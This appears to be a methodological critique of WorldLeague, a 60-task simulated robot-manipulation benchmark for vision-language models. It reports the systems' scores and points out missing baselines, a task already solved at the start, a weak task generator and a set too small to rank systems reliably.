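*Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, November 2026) introduced WorldLeague, a set of 60 tasks in simulated rooms, such as turning a cutting board to fit a narrow slot or stacking a board and two boxes into a tower that stands. Vision-language models choose where a robot moves, grasps and lets go, and a controller carries out the motion. A system earns partial credit for each requirement it meets. Claude Fable 5.2 did best of the 13 systems tested, completing 13 tasks and averaging 28.58 out of 100.

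Zhou and colleagues used reference runs to confirm that the tasks can be solved. They also describe a generator for new versions of the tasks, with conditions similar to the screening described above. In the slot tasks, the object must not fit in its starting orientation, so pushing it straight in always fails. In some memory tasks, two different histories lead to the same current view but call for different objects, so a player who ignores the history can't choose correctly in both cases. A reviewer then looks for unintended shortcuts.

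For the stacking and ramp tasks, the generator requires one plan that works and one that fails. This condition is weak because almost any task has a plan that fails. It would be stronger if the failing plan had to be the one that an obvious rule of thumb produces. The 13 systems also played a fixed set of 60 levels, which the researchers inspected by hand, rather than generated levels.

Zhou and colleagues report no results for a random, scripted or human player, and their data suggest they needed at least a player that does nothing. In one task, the goal is to have an object in a container, and the object starts there. All eight vision-language models passed this task, and it was the only one that Gemini-Decision-1 and Jev-1.14.0 completed.

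The starting scenes may give away more than that. Jev-1.14.0's whole score of 4.64 comes from four sources:

- the container task
- one requirement out of three in each of three tasks with mirrors
- one requirement out of three in a task with a tray
- partial credit for navigation.

All eight vision-language models met those mirror and tray requirements, and three others had the same navigation score as Jev-1.14.0. A robot that stood still might earn much of this credit, though this would need to be tested. Claude Fable 5.2 would still score far above such a robot, but several of the weaker systems might not.

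The set is also small for ranking systems. By the formula above, 60 tasks can reliably distinguish a system that completes 15 per cent of them only from one that completes at least about 37 per cent. GPT-6.1-Sol completed 15 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 about 22, too small a gap to rank them reliably. When Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-6.1-Sol again with a different random seed, its average score barely changed (22.28 and 21.44), but its result differed on 11 of the 60 tasks.

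Seven tasks specifically test physical reasoning, and every system scored zero on six of them. In the seventh, GPT-6.1-Sol built the tower, but only in one of its two runs. Nobody can tell from these results whether a system was following a rule of thumb. The generator could supply easier versions of the seven tasks, which would be more informative than harder ones.
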